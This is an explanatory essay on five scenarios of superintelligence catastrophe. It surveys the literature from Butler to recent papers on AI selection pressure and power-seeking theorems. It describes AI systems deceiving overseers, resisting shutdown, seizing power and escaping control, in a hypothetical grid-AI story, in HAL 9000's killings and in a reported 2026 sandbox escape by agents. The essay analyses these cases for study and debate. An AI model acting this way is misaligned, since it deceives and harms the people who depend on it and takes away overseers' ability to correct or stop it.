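# Five scenarios of superintelligence catastrophe: extermination, enslavement, manipulation, seizure of power and loss of control

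## What are the five scenarios?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field of thought that matters. Writers have worried since the nineteenth century about machines that outgrow their makers. Five kinds of harm recur in novels, films, philosophy and computer science: the machine kills people, enslaves them, manipulates them, seizes power over them, or slips out of their control. This grouping helps to sort a scattered literature, but it has no official standing, and the scenarios overlap a good deal.

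### Basic terms

The definition of superintelligence follows one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). To qualify, a system must outperform the best human experts in almost every field, including chemistry, law and military planning. A chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else does not meet this definition.

An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcome. A program told to book the cheapest flight to Lisbon is an agent if it compares several sites, notices that a payment has failed and tries again another way. An agent may or may not have feelings. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated". He was answering the objection that machines cannot have motives because they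 feel neither pleasure nor pain, though he added that they might turn out to feel both. Saying that a machine wants something can mean only that it behaves as if it were motivated.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because doing so helps it achieve something else. If a woman saves money to visit her daughter in Canada, the visit is her final goal and saving is an instrumental one. Much of the argument about AI depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in operation.

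Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory works as programmed, but the program doesn't account for whether anyone will buy the bottles.

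An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An asteroid strike that killed everyone would be one, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A plague that killed half the world would not be one if the survivors could rebuild. The same threshold applies to all five scenarios. A machine that tricked one country's voters in one election would do serious harm but would fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

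### The five scenarios and the harm in each

In the extermination scenario, a superintelligence kills all or nearly all humans. It might do this directly, for instance with an engineered disease, or indirectly, by using up something people need to live, such as farmland.

Enslavement leaves people alive but forces them to work or confines them. This is harmful even if their keepers are kind. In the story *With Folded Hands* (1947), robots built to serve people and guard them from harm end up forbidding every activity that carries a risk of injury.

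In the manipulation scenario, a superintelligence uses deceit, flattery or weaknesses in people's reasoning to get them to believe or do what suits its goals. People still vote, sign contracts and give orders, but the superintelligence has corrupted the judgement behind those decisions.

In a seizure of power, a superintelligence, or a small group of people who control one, comes to rule people without their consent. Seizing power worldwide would require what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate the world against all opposition. The harm is the lack of consent, so it remains even if the new ruler governs well. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), for example, two defence computers take over the world and end war, as their builders had wished.

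Loss of control, in its full sense, means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, though writers also use the phrase for milder cases. The harm is that nobody is in charge, even if nobody is attacked.

### One story, five labels

Loss of control can happen even while an AI is doing its job well. Suppose a country puts an AI in charge of its electricity grid, with the goal of keeping supply steady at the lowest cost. The lights stay on and bills stay low. But over the years, the engineers who understood the old control rooms retire, the software spreads to sites that nobody has recorded, and the energy ministry eventually discovers that it can no longer switch the system off.

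A minister then proposes to build a manual backup. A backup costs money, so the system manipulates her by sending her department forecasts that exaggerate the danger of blackouts during the work, and she drops the plan. Parliament votes to replace the system anyway. The system seizes power by cutting off the capital's electricity until the members reverse their vote, and from then on it dictates the budget and the building code. It still cannot repair its own lines, so it enslaves repair crews, assigning them to the substations and heating their families' homes only while they work. Extermination follows some years later, when robots can do the repairs. Households are now the most expensive and least predictable load on the grid, so the system disconnects them in January, and most of the population freezes to death.

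The labels in this story name different kinds of thing. Forced labour and death are outcomes for the people of the country. The false forecasts and the blackout are means, and the system could have used others, such as bribing the minister or wrecking her backup. Manipulation and seizure of power are mostly means, but people have reason to mind being deceived or ruled without consent even if nothing worse follows, and the story could have stopped at either point. Loss of control is a condition that made the later steps easier but did not make them happen; the country might have lived for decades with a grid that nobody could switch off. Loss of control also doesn't have to come first, since a general could seize power in a coup with the help of a system fully under his control.

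Adding up the probabilities of the five scenarios overstates the total risk, because a single chain of events can count under all five headings. Similarly, a defence against one means of causing a catastrophe can leave others available. Training ministers to spot false forecasts, for example, would not stop a superintelligence from causing a blackout.

### Four questions to put to each scenario

A story about a dangerous machine is hard to assess, but it helps to ask what goal the machine would have, what abilities and what access it would need, and why human defences would fail.

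The grid system's goal is a steady, cheap supply of electricity. The abilities it needs grow over the scenario, from predicting which forecast will sway a minister to running a country. Access is the weak spot, because the country gave the system control of the switches at the start. An equally capable system that only marked school essays would have needed many more steps to gain power. The defences had decayed before anyone needed them.

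Two older arguments are still relevant to that last question. Wiener argued that a machine may act so fast that people understand what it is doing only after the damage is done. The ability to switch it off is then of little use, because they "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles are sound but give no feedback about the body's position, so the patient cannot stand.

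The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman machine confined. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. The captive would have a year to plan for every half-minute that passed outside, and Vinge had little doubt that it would find a way out. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine such machines and use their results safely. Vinge also rejected building strict rules into the machine's mind, arguing that rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. The thought experiment is persuasive about how much time the captive would have, but less so about its access to the outside world. Planning helps the captive only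 if something it can send over the link changes what happens outside.

### Where the idea came from

Several of the five scenarios already appear in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter that the English writer Samuel Butler sent to a Christchurch newspaper under the name Cellarius while living in New Zealand. Butler treats machinery as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than plants and animals, and in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. His machines have no ambition, jealousy or greed, but they come to rule because more people every day spend their lives tending them. Humans end up roughly where horses and dogs are now, well looked after and probably better off than in their wild state.

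Butler also argued that the machines would not wipe people out, because they would need humans to build, fuel and repair them, at least until they could reproduce by themselves. He proposed destroying every machine at once, and said that if people thought this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Some of this is a joke (in the letter he looks forward to a "fertile union between two steam engines"), but he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people have banned machinery for fear of being enslaved by it.

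The massacre scenario dates from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which also introduced the word "robot", from a Slavonic word for forced labour. Čapek's artificial workers rise up in anger and slaughter most of humanity. In doing so they lose the secret of making more robots, for which they had depended on humans. Butler had counted on that dependence to keep people alive.

Computing pioneers took the idea at least partly out of fiction. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. It is unclear how seriously he meant this. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on his views of machine intelligence, points out that he was targeting intellectuals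 who feared for their jobs. In another warning that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing allowed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he thought the species would still feel greatly humbled.

Wiener, who also cited Butler, considered the problem from the slaveholder's point of view. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have directed their less intelligent Roman masters. With machines, he saw a danger that people would give them a purpose that only resembles what people want, and then be unable to intervene.

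In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to a Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the more hopeful claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Such a machine would surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it would design better machines than people can, and those would design better ones still. It would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this passage and complains that Good did not pursue its most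 disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that a machine of this kind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made Good's condition its main subject. It opens with a fable about sparrows who set out to find an owl chick and raise it as a servant, but put off working out how to tame an owl until they have one. The book's central claim is that a superintelligence could take over the world as a step towards an unrelated goal, and that people would find it very hard to give the machine a goal they could safely live with.

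### Another way to sort the dangers

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, sorts scenarios by who is responsible. It deals only with omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. It also has five categories: omnicide intended by a state, by an institution such as a company, by a few individuals, or by an AI, and omnicide that no one intended. Each scenario goes into the first category it fits, so the categories don't overlap, and together they cover every possible omnicide.

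They treat killing nearly everyone as intentional omnicide even if the killer meant to kill only some people, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. In their story about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine as a bargaining chip. The bargaining fails and most of humanity dies.

The categories in the two groupings do not correspond one to one. In Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI that kills on purpose, a social-media system uses a robot to bribe and implicitly threaten an employee into handing over the code of a more general AI. The two systems announce that they control the internet, and win a world war with the help of humans who side with them. The survivors lead pleasant lives under their rule, many of them in love with AI companions whose task is to placate them. Once robots can run the whole economy,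 the systems harvest living things, including people, for fuel and building material. Critch and Tsimerman count all this as one case, but in the fivefold grouping it includes manipulation, seizure of power and a mild form of captivity before extermination.

Extermination appears in all of their categories. In one of their futures, states fight with drone fleets that follow automatic rules of retaliation, and no superintelligence has to choose anything. In another, robots become the main producers and consumers, solar panels replace crops because they are more profitable, and people starve although nobody wanted them dead.

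Critch and Tsimerman's scheme helps with prevention because it separates catastrophes that need different safeguards, such as a treaty between states or a defense against lone terrorists. It leaves out every future in which people survive, including permanent captivity and rule without consent, and Critch and Tsimerman say they have set other ethical issues aside. It also depends on knowing when a machine intends to kill. It classes the systems that harvest people for fuel as intentional killers, but not the economy that paves over the farmland, although in both stories the machines are after material or land and the people are in the way.

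## Do the scenarios assume a machine with human motives?

Novels and films usually give a machine a human-like motive, such as hatred, fear of death, pride or the wish to dominate. People have these drives because of their evolution and social life. Attributing them to something that may lack them is called anthropomorphism.

### The motive in each scenario

In the popular version of extermination, the machine hates or fears people. Čapek's robots kill out of anger. Skynet, the defence network in the *Terminator* films, starts a nuclear war, and popular culture treats it as malicious. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, many people in the field dislike comparisons with Skynet for that reason. Others defend them because Skynet's behaviour also makes sense without malice, as a way to remove the threat that humans pose to its goals.

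A machine that enslaves people is usually assumed to have human motives, such as a wish for servants or revenge. In Harlan Ellison's story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (1967), a computer that has wiped out the rest of humanity keeps five people alive to torture them, because it hates the species that built it. A machine with no desire for comfort, status or cruelty would need another reason to keep captives. It might have a practical use for them, or it might confine them to keep them safe, as the robots do in *With Folded Hands*.

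A machine could deceive people without the cunning self-interest that the manipulation scenario gives it. A program that falsely tells customers a hotel is nearly full may have no goal except bookings. The robot in the film *Ex Machina* (2014), by contrast, acts for her own benefit when she charms a young programmer into helping her escape, then leaves him locked in the building.

The motive for a seizure of power is ambition, although fictional AIs show it less consistently than their reputation suggests. According to AISafety.info, a fictional AI that tries to take over the world usually does so as a step towards another goal. Colossus, for instance, takes over to prevent war.

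Of the five scenarios, loss of control needs a human motive least, though it becomes a rebellion if the machine is imagined as resenting orders. In the earlier story about the electricity grid, the country lost control because engineers retired and the software spread to sites that nobody had recorded, before the system had done anything against anyone.

### HAL 9000

The computer HAL 9000 in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) shows how hard it can be to tell a human motive from bad instructions. HAL runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter, with two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, awake and three others in hibernation. HAL reports that a part of the antenna system is about to fail. The astronauts find nothing wrong with the part, so they shut themselves in a pod where HAL can't hear them and discuss disconnecting HAL. HAL reads their lips, then kills Poole while he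 is outside the ship, cuts off the sleepers' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL, which pleads with him and says it is afraid.

On one reading, HAL kills because it fears death. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun describe the attack as "an act of self-preservation". This reading fits the timing, since HAL turns on the crew only after learning of the plan to disconnect it.

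The other reading starts from HAL's orders. After the disconnection, a recorded briefing tells Bowman that the ship is following up evidence of intelligent life beyond Earth. HAL had known this all along and had orders to keep it from him. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name, developed alongside the film, this secrecy conflicts with HAL's basic task of passing on information without distorting or concealing it. HAL begins to make mistakes under the strain, and the astronauts consider disconnecting it, which would stop it from completing the mission. Killing the crew would prevent the disconnection and remove the need to deceive them. AISafety.info similarly lists the film among stories about an AI whose task looks harmless or beneficial but whose aims differ from its creators'.

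The film leaves both readings open. Early on, Bowman tells a television interviewer that HAL acts as if it has genuine emotions because its programmers wanted the crew to find it easier to talk to. He adds that nobody can say whether the feelings are real. HAL's plea at the end could therefore express terror, or it could just be the way HAL was programmed to speak. Clarke's novel combines the two explanations. The conflicting orders cause the breakdown, but HAL also believes that disconnection is death, because it has never slept.

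The readings differ over what would have saved the crew. If HAL feared death, it would have resisted disconnection even after the mission was over and the secret was out. If its orders caused the killings, mission control could have prevented them by briefing Bowman and Poole before launch.

### The evolutionary objection

Zador and LeCun think that stories like HAL's come from confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. People expect the two to go together because humans descend from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain social dominance and leave more offspring. In their account, intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. It doesn't supply the goal, any more than horns supply the wish to fight. Animals have survival instincts because of natural selection. AI systems have no such history, so Zador and LeCun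 expect them to serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun conclude from other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over them.

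Elephants and orangutans show that a creature can be intelligent without craving rank, but they still try hard to stay alive, so they support only part of the argument. The case for machines without a survival instinct rests on the claim that nothing in the machines' history would have produced one.

Zador and LeCun also conclude that even in the worst case robots will remain under human command, which is a much stronger claim than that machines lack a lust for power. In an online exchange with them, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that the behaviour he worries about needs no built-in emotions, because a machine can have reason to prevent its own shutdown simply to finish its task. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

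### Could selection breed selfish machines?

Another reply accepts that evolution makes creatures selfish but holds that AI is subject to evolution too. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces exposes AI systems to natural selection. He relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Things without genes can meet these conditions. Web browsers vary, each version builds on the last, and users abandoned Internet Explorer for rivals such as Chrome until Microsoft moved to a browser based on the same technology as Chrome.

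Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes over time, which contains no reference to biology. Let z be the amount of a trait that an individual has, and w the number of copies it leaves. If copies exactly resemble their originals, the average amount of the trait changes in one generation by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average number of copies, and the covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The full equation has a second term for differences between copies and originals. Suppose half of all AI sales agents never break the law, and the other half break it whenever they can get away with it. If companies copy the lawbreakers 1.2 times as often as the others, lawbreakers make up about 86 per cent of the agents after ten generations. If fines and wary customers reduce that ratio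 to 0.8, their share instead falls to about 10 per cent.

The equation holds in both cases, so Hendrycks needs a separate argument that selfish traits will spread. He argues that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told "don't break the law", and will generally outperform it. A company whose AI has made no mistakes for months will check it less and give it vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back will lose to those that don't. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them. Since an AI generation might last minutes or less, this process could move much faster than biological evolution.

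Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread its own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that reaches its host by making an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. The fluke does this without malice, and an AI could be selfish without malice too. His argument therefore doesn't assume that machines have human motives, although it predicts that they will act as if they had several.

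This definition of selfishness is very broad, though. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, includes AIs that help people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand. Spreadsheet software that took over bookkeepers' work would also count as selfish. Many small changes of this kind could add up to a serious loss of human influence, but they are poor evidence that a machine will resist being switched off.

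### Wolves and dogs

In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents and some dogs leave more offspring than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because when a dog attacks people, they kill it or keep it from breeding.

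Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness tends to come from blind selection, in which no one with foresight decides who reproduces. They accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He defines it broadly enough to include breeding, but his prediction of selfish machines, they say, holds only for the blind kind. In an appendix, he sets the difference aside as having little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect Lewontin's conditions, but argue that it is crucial to what sort of creature results. In terms of the Price equation, a breeder can make the covariance between selfishness and reproduction negative.

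They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. In biology, offspring typically inherit from a few parents and change in small steps, whereas AI developers copy ideas from rival companies and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Above all, developers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they choose which systems to release.

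Biologists commonly call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich considered AI systems still domesticated when they wrote, because GPT-4 was not producing GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that domesticated AIs could still be dangerous, since an army might select them for their ability to kill, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness.

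Boudry and Friederich argue that market competition need not take the choice away from individual breeders. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer over the decades despite predictions that competition would erode nuclear safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and carelessness costs them a lot of money. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988, for example, revealed security failures at Pan Am and led to settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because engineers know the specific ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI could do harm in ways that nobody has listed. But they see no reason why this difficulty should favour selfish systems in particular.

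Boudry and Friederich also concede that developers don't fully understand how their systems work, but note that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. However, a breeder who can judge only behaviour selects animals that seem tame, and Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that might help an AI to spread. A selfish system that understood the test could hide its aims to pass. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain how it became so. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it doesn't cover selfish aims that arise in some other way, and they say explicitly that they have not ruled out such catastrophes.

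In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of the paper, Boudry (2025) notes that even dogs have kept some of the wolf's traits. They still bite now and then and resist going to the vet. He would like AI to resemble the cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which was bred to want to be eaten and recommends cuts of itself to diners. AI systems have no wild ancestors, although many learn from text written by people, who do have a survival instinct.

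Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that blind selection could make AIs selfish and very dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision and competed for computing power and money. They call this going feral, and cite a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which the military walls off a huge park, lets millions of robots fight over a factory inside it, and allows the winners to build the next generation. But they doubt that a superintelligence in charge of its own improvement would submit to such a clumsy process. It would more likely design its successors deliberately, and their motives would then depend on what it was already trying to achieve.

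The scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry have since renewed the evolutionary warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Boudry explains in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that they, like him, distinguish cases in which humans control reproduction from cases in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. They disagree with him mainly about how close we are to such an environment, and they think evolving AI could be dangerous well before it reached human-level intelligence.

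In his latest reply, *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry argues that the word "goal" misleads people. He says a programmed goal is a narrow target that ends with the task, unlike the lasting drives of an evolved creature with a sense of self. A language model, he writes, will sit idle forever if nobody prompts it. He sides with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers even the term "superintelligence" incoherent and wants more input from cognitive science.

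That is true of a chatbot, but people now set AI agents to work for long stretches without further instructions. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. A commenter on Boudry's essay cited the case as evidence that a system can act against people without malice or ego. The break-in shows that a system can do harm while pursuing the kind of narrow, programmed goal that Boudry describes, though it doesn't show that the agents had evolved drives.

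### Do scholars make the same mistake?

We can learn little about the academic case for worry from anthropomorphism in films. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records. After removing duplicates, they screened 188 and kept 110 for closer reading, of which 81 met their criteria. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

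They found that anthropomorphic ideas of AI prevail. Many papers present humans and machines as rivals, often citing the Turing test or victories at chess and Go. Many also define a dangerous AI by traits such as consciousness or sentience, and tend to assume, without explaining how, that machines will acquire them. One paper in the sample predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", much like the reading of HAL as a machine afraid to die.

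They also found that almost no paper discusses the material and social conditions that an out-of-control AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics. One exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI will run into physical limits and resource shortages. The omission matters whatever a machine's motives, because even a hateful machine would need hardware and electricity.

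The finding about anthropomorphism is harder to interpret. Bareis and colleagues don't report how many of the 81 papers ascribe human motives to machines, only that "many" or "a considerable proportion" show some anthropomorphic tendency. They also use the term broadly enough to cover comparisons of ability. Leonard Dung, another philosopher in their sample, describes a dangerous AI as one that is better than humans at things like planning, persuasion and hacking, without ascribing hatred or ambition to it.

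The sample also contains nothing later than September 2024 and leaves out the books and online forums where much of the debate takes place, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The reviewers are open critics of the field. They call its predictions "wishful-worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with today's real ones, and they want policymakers to pay more attention to the harms that AI is already causing. Their complaint about missing preconditions doesn't depend on that view, and anyone can check it against the papers. To find out how much of the academic case rests on human motives, someone would have to go through the 81 papers and count the arguments that fail without them.

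## Could a machine without human motives still be dangerous?

Many AI researchers think it could. Their argument combines instrumental convergence with the claim that a highly intelligent machine might have almost any final goal. Such a machine could harm people because they were in its way or were using something it needed, even if it felt nothing about them.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom calls the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis, because it treats intelligence and goals as independent, like axes at right angles. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow explains that on this view, intelligence itself doesn't incline an agent toward any particular goal. A superintelligence might want only to make paperclips, or to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

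A simple chess program shows how this could be true. One part looks ahead through possible moves, and another scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search just as effectively for a way to lose.

The thesis is only about what is possible. Gallow notes that a system trained for a particular task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing, though he sets this worry aside to test the rest of the argument. Language models also aren't neatly divided into parts as the chess program is, because the same training produces both their abilities and their tendencies.

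### Coffee and paperclips

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney names the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) as the most prominent advocates of instrumental convergence. Russell, who relied on the same idea in his reply to Zador and LeCun, illustrates it with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

The best-known example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from 2003, a superintelligence whose only goal is that there should be as many paperclips as possible. It has reason to stop anyone from switching it off or reprogramming it to value something else, because either would mean fewer paperclips. It needs metal, energy and factories, and it never has enough, since one more paperclip is always possible. Eventually it converts everything within reach into paperclips, including people. Yudkowsky, a prominent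 writer on the dangers of AI, says that such a machine neither hates nor loves you, but you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

The paperclip machine is dangerous largely because its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A machine built to make one box would have far less use for the solar system's resources. But a goal that sounds modest can also be endless. Bostrom argued that even a machine built only to calculate the decimals of pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove anyone who might interfere.

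### How often would staying on be best?

A small calculation makes the argument more precise. An agent must choose between shutting down, which leads to a single outcome, and staying on, which lets it pick any one of n other outcomes. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give every outcome a random value, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is the right choice unless shutdown happens to come out on top, so

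P(staying on is best) = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

A goal picked at random will usually rank some other outcome above shutdown, because shutdown is only one outcome among many. The agent doesn't need to dislike shutdown as such. If it has two outcomes open to it besides shutdown, the probability that it prefers one of them is 2/3. With ten, the probability is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the agent loses nothing by staying on. But resisting shutdown might take time, for example to outwit engineers. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and resisting reduces the value of staying on by 0.2, the probability that staying on is best falls from 67 to 47 per cent with two outcomes open, and from 91 to 71 per cent with ten.

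The agent must also be able to choose what happens after it stays on. If a coin toss picks between the two outcomes instead, staying on is best only half the time, because the average of the two values is as likely to fall below the value of shutdown as above it.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Alexander Turner, Smith and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind. They use a standard model called a Markov decision process. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and its actions determine, perhaps with some randomness, which state comes next. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

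They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The power of an agent in state s is

Power(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer influence. γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step into the future. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

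If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down for good has power 1/2, the average reward of the only state it will ever occupy. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such draws.

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about what "most" of them favour requires a careful definition of "most". Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. They say an action tends to be optimal if, whichever function they started with, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as favour the alternative.

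Suppose an agent can end up in one of two rooms or shut down, and the rewards for these three states are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. A room has the highest reward in four of the six possible orders. The proof pairs each order in which shutdown has the highest reward with one in which the first room does, by swapping their two rewards. Shutdown therefore can't have the highest reward in a majority of orders. The orders in which the second room has the highest reward have no such pair and also favour staying on.

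Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies for agents maximising their long-run average reward tend to avoid a state with no way out if the agent could settle in several others instead. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which a player caught by a ghost stays in a "game over" state for ever. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best not to die immediately, even though most of them are nothing like the game's usual score.

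The results apply to optimal policies in a finite world whose state the agent can always observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are not like this and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to carry over but have not proved it. They also concede that some shuffled versions of a reward function may be more likely than others to occur in practice.

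Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, summarises two such results. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the argument to a broad class of decision-makers that can be directed towards many different goals. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that an agent that has learned one of the many goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

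Turner himself has warned against applying conclusions about optimal policies too quickly to trained ones. Training uses reward to adjust a system's behaviour, but the resulting system need not be trying to get reward. *The Veto Variable* treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a loss.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

A machine can avoid being switched off without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

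This gap is one reason the philosopher David Thorstad rejects such theorems as evidence of existential risk. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raised five challenges to the leading theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity is permanently disempowered. The third claim is the one that matters for catastrophe. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

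Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the doubt that convergence would push AIs as far as destroying humanity. They compare AIs to nation-states, which may seek power without wiping out every rival because they may care at least a little about people who live elsewhere.

Power, as these theorems define it, need not come at anyone's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would accept any topping anyone suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

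Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes, and imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions would favour going to Dreamland. By the earlier calculation, with a hundred such states and two outcomes outside Dreamland, going there would be best with probability 100/102, or 98 per cent. Engineers could then supposedly remove the danger by telling their machines about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

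The objection shows that the count depends on how we divide up the possibilities, but this is less of a problem for Russell's example. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee would gain nothing from any state in Dreamland, because none of them contains the coffee. It would stay out because its goal is in the outside world, even if Dreamland had a million states.

We may also learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many other terrible things he could do to her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. But his upbringing and his capacity to learn made those other values unlikely, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out decent. He thinks the same could be true of an AI that learns well and has reasonably good training. The theorem covers neither learning nor training,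 so we can't use it to judge whether he is right.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

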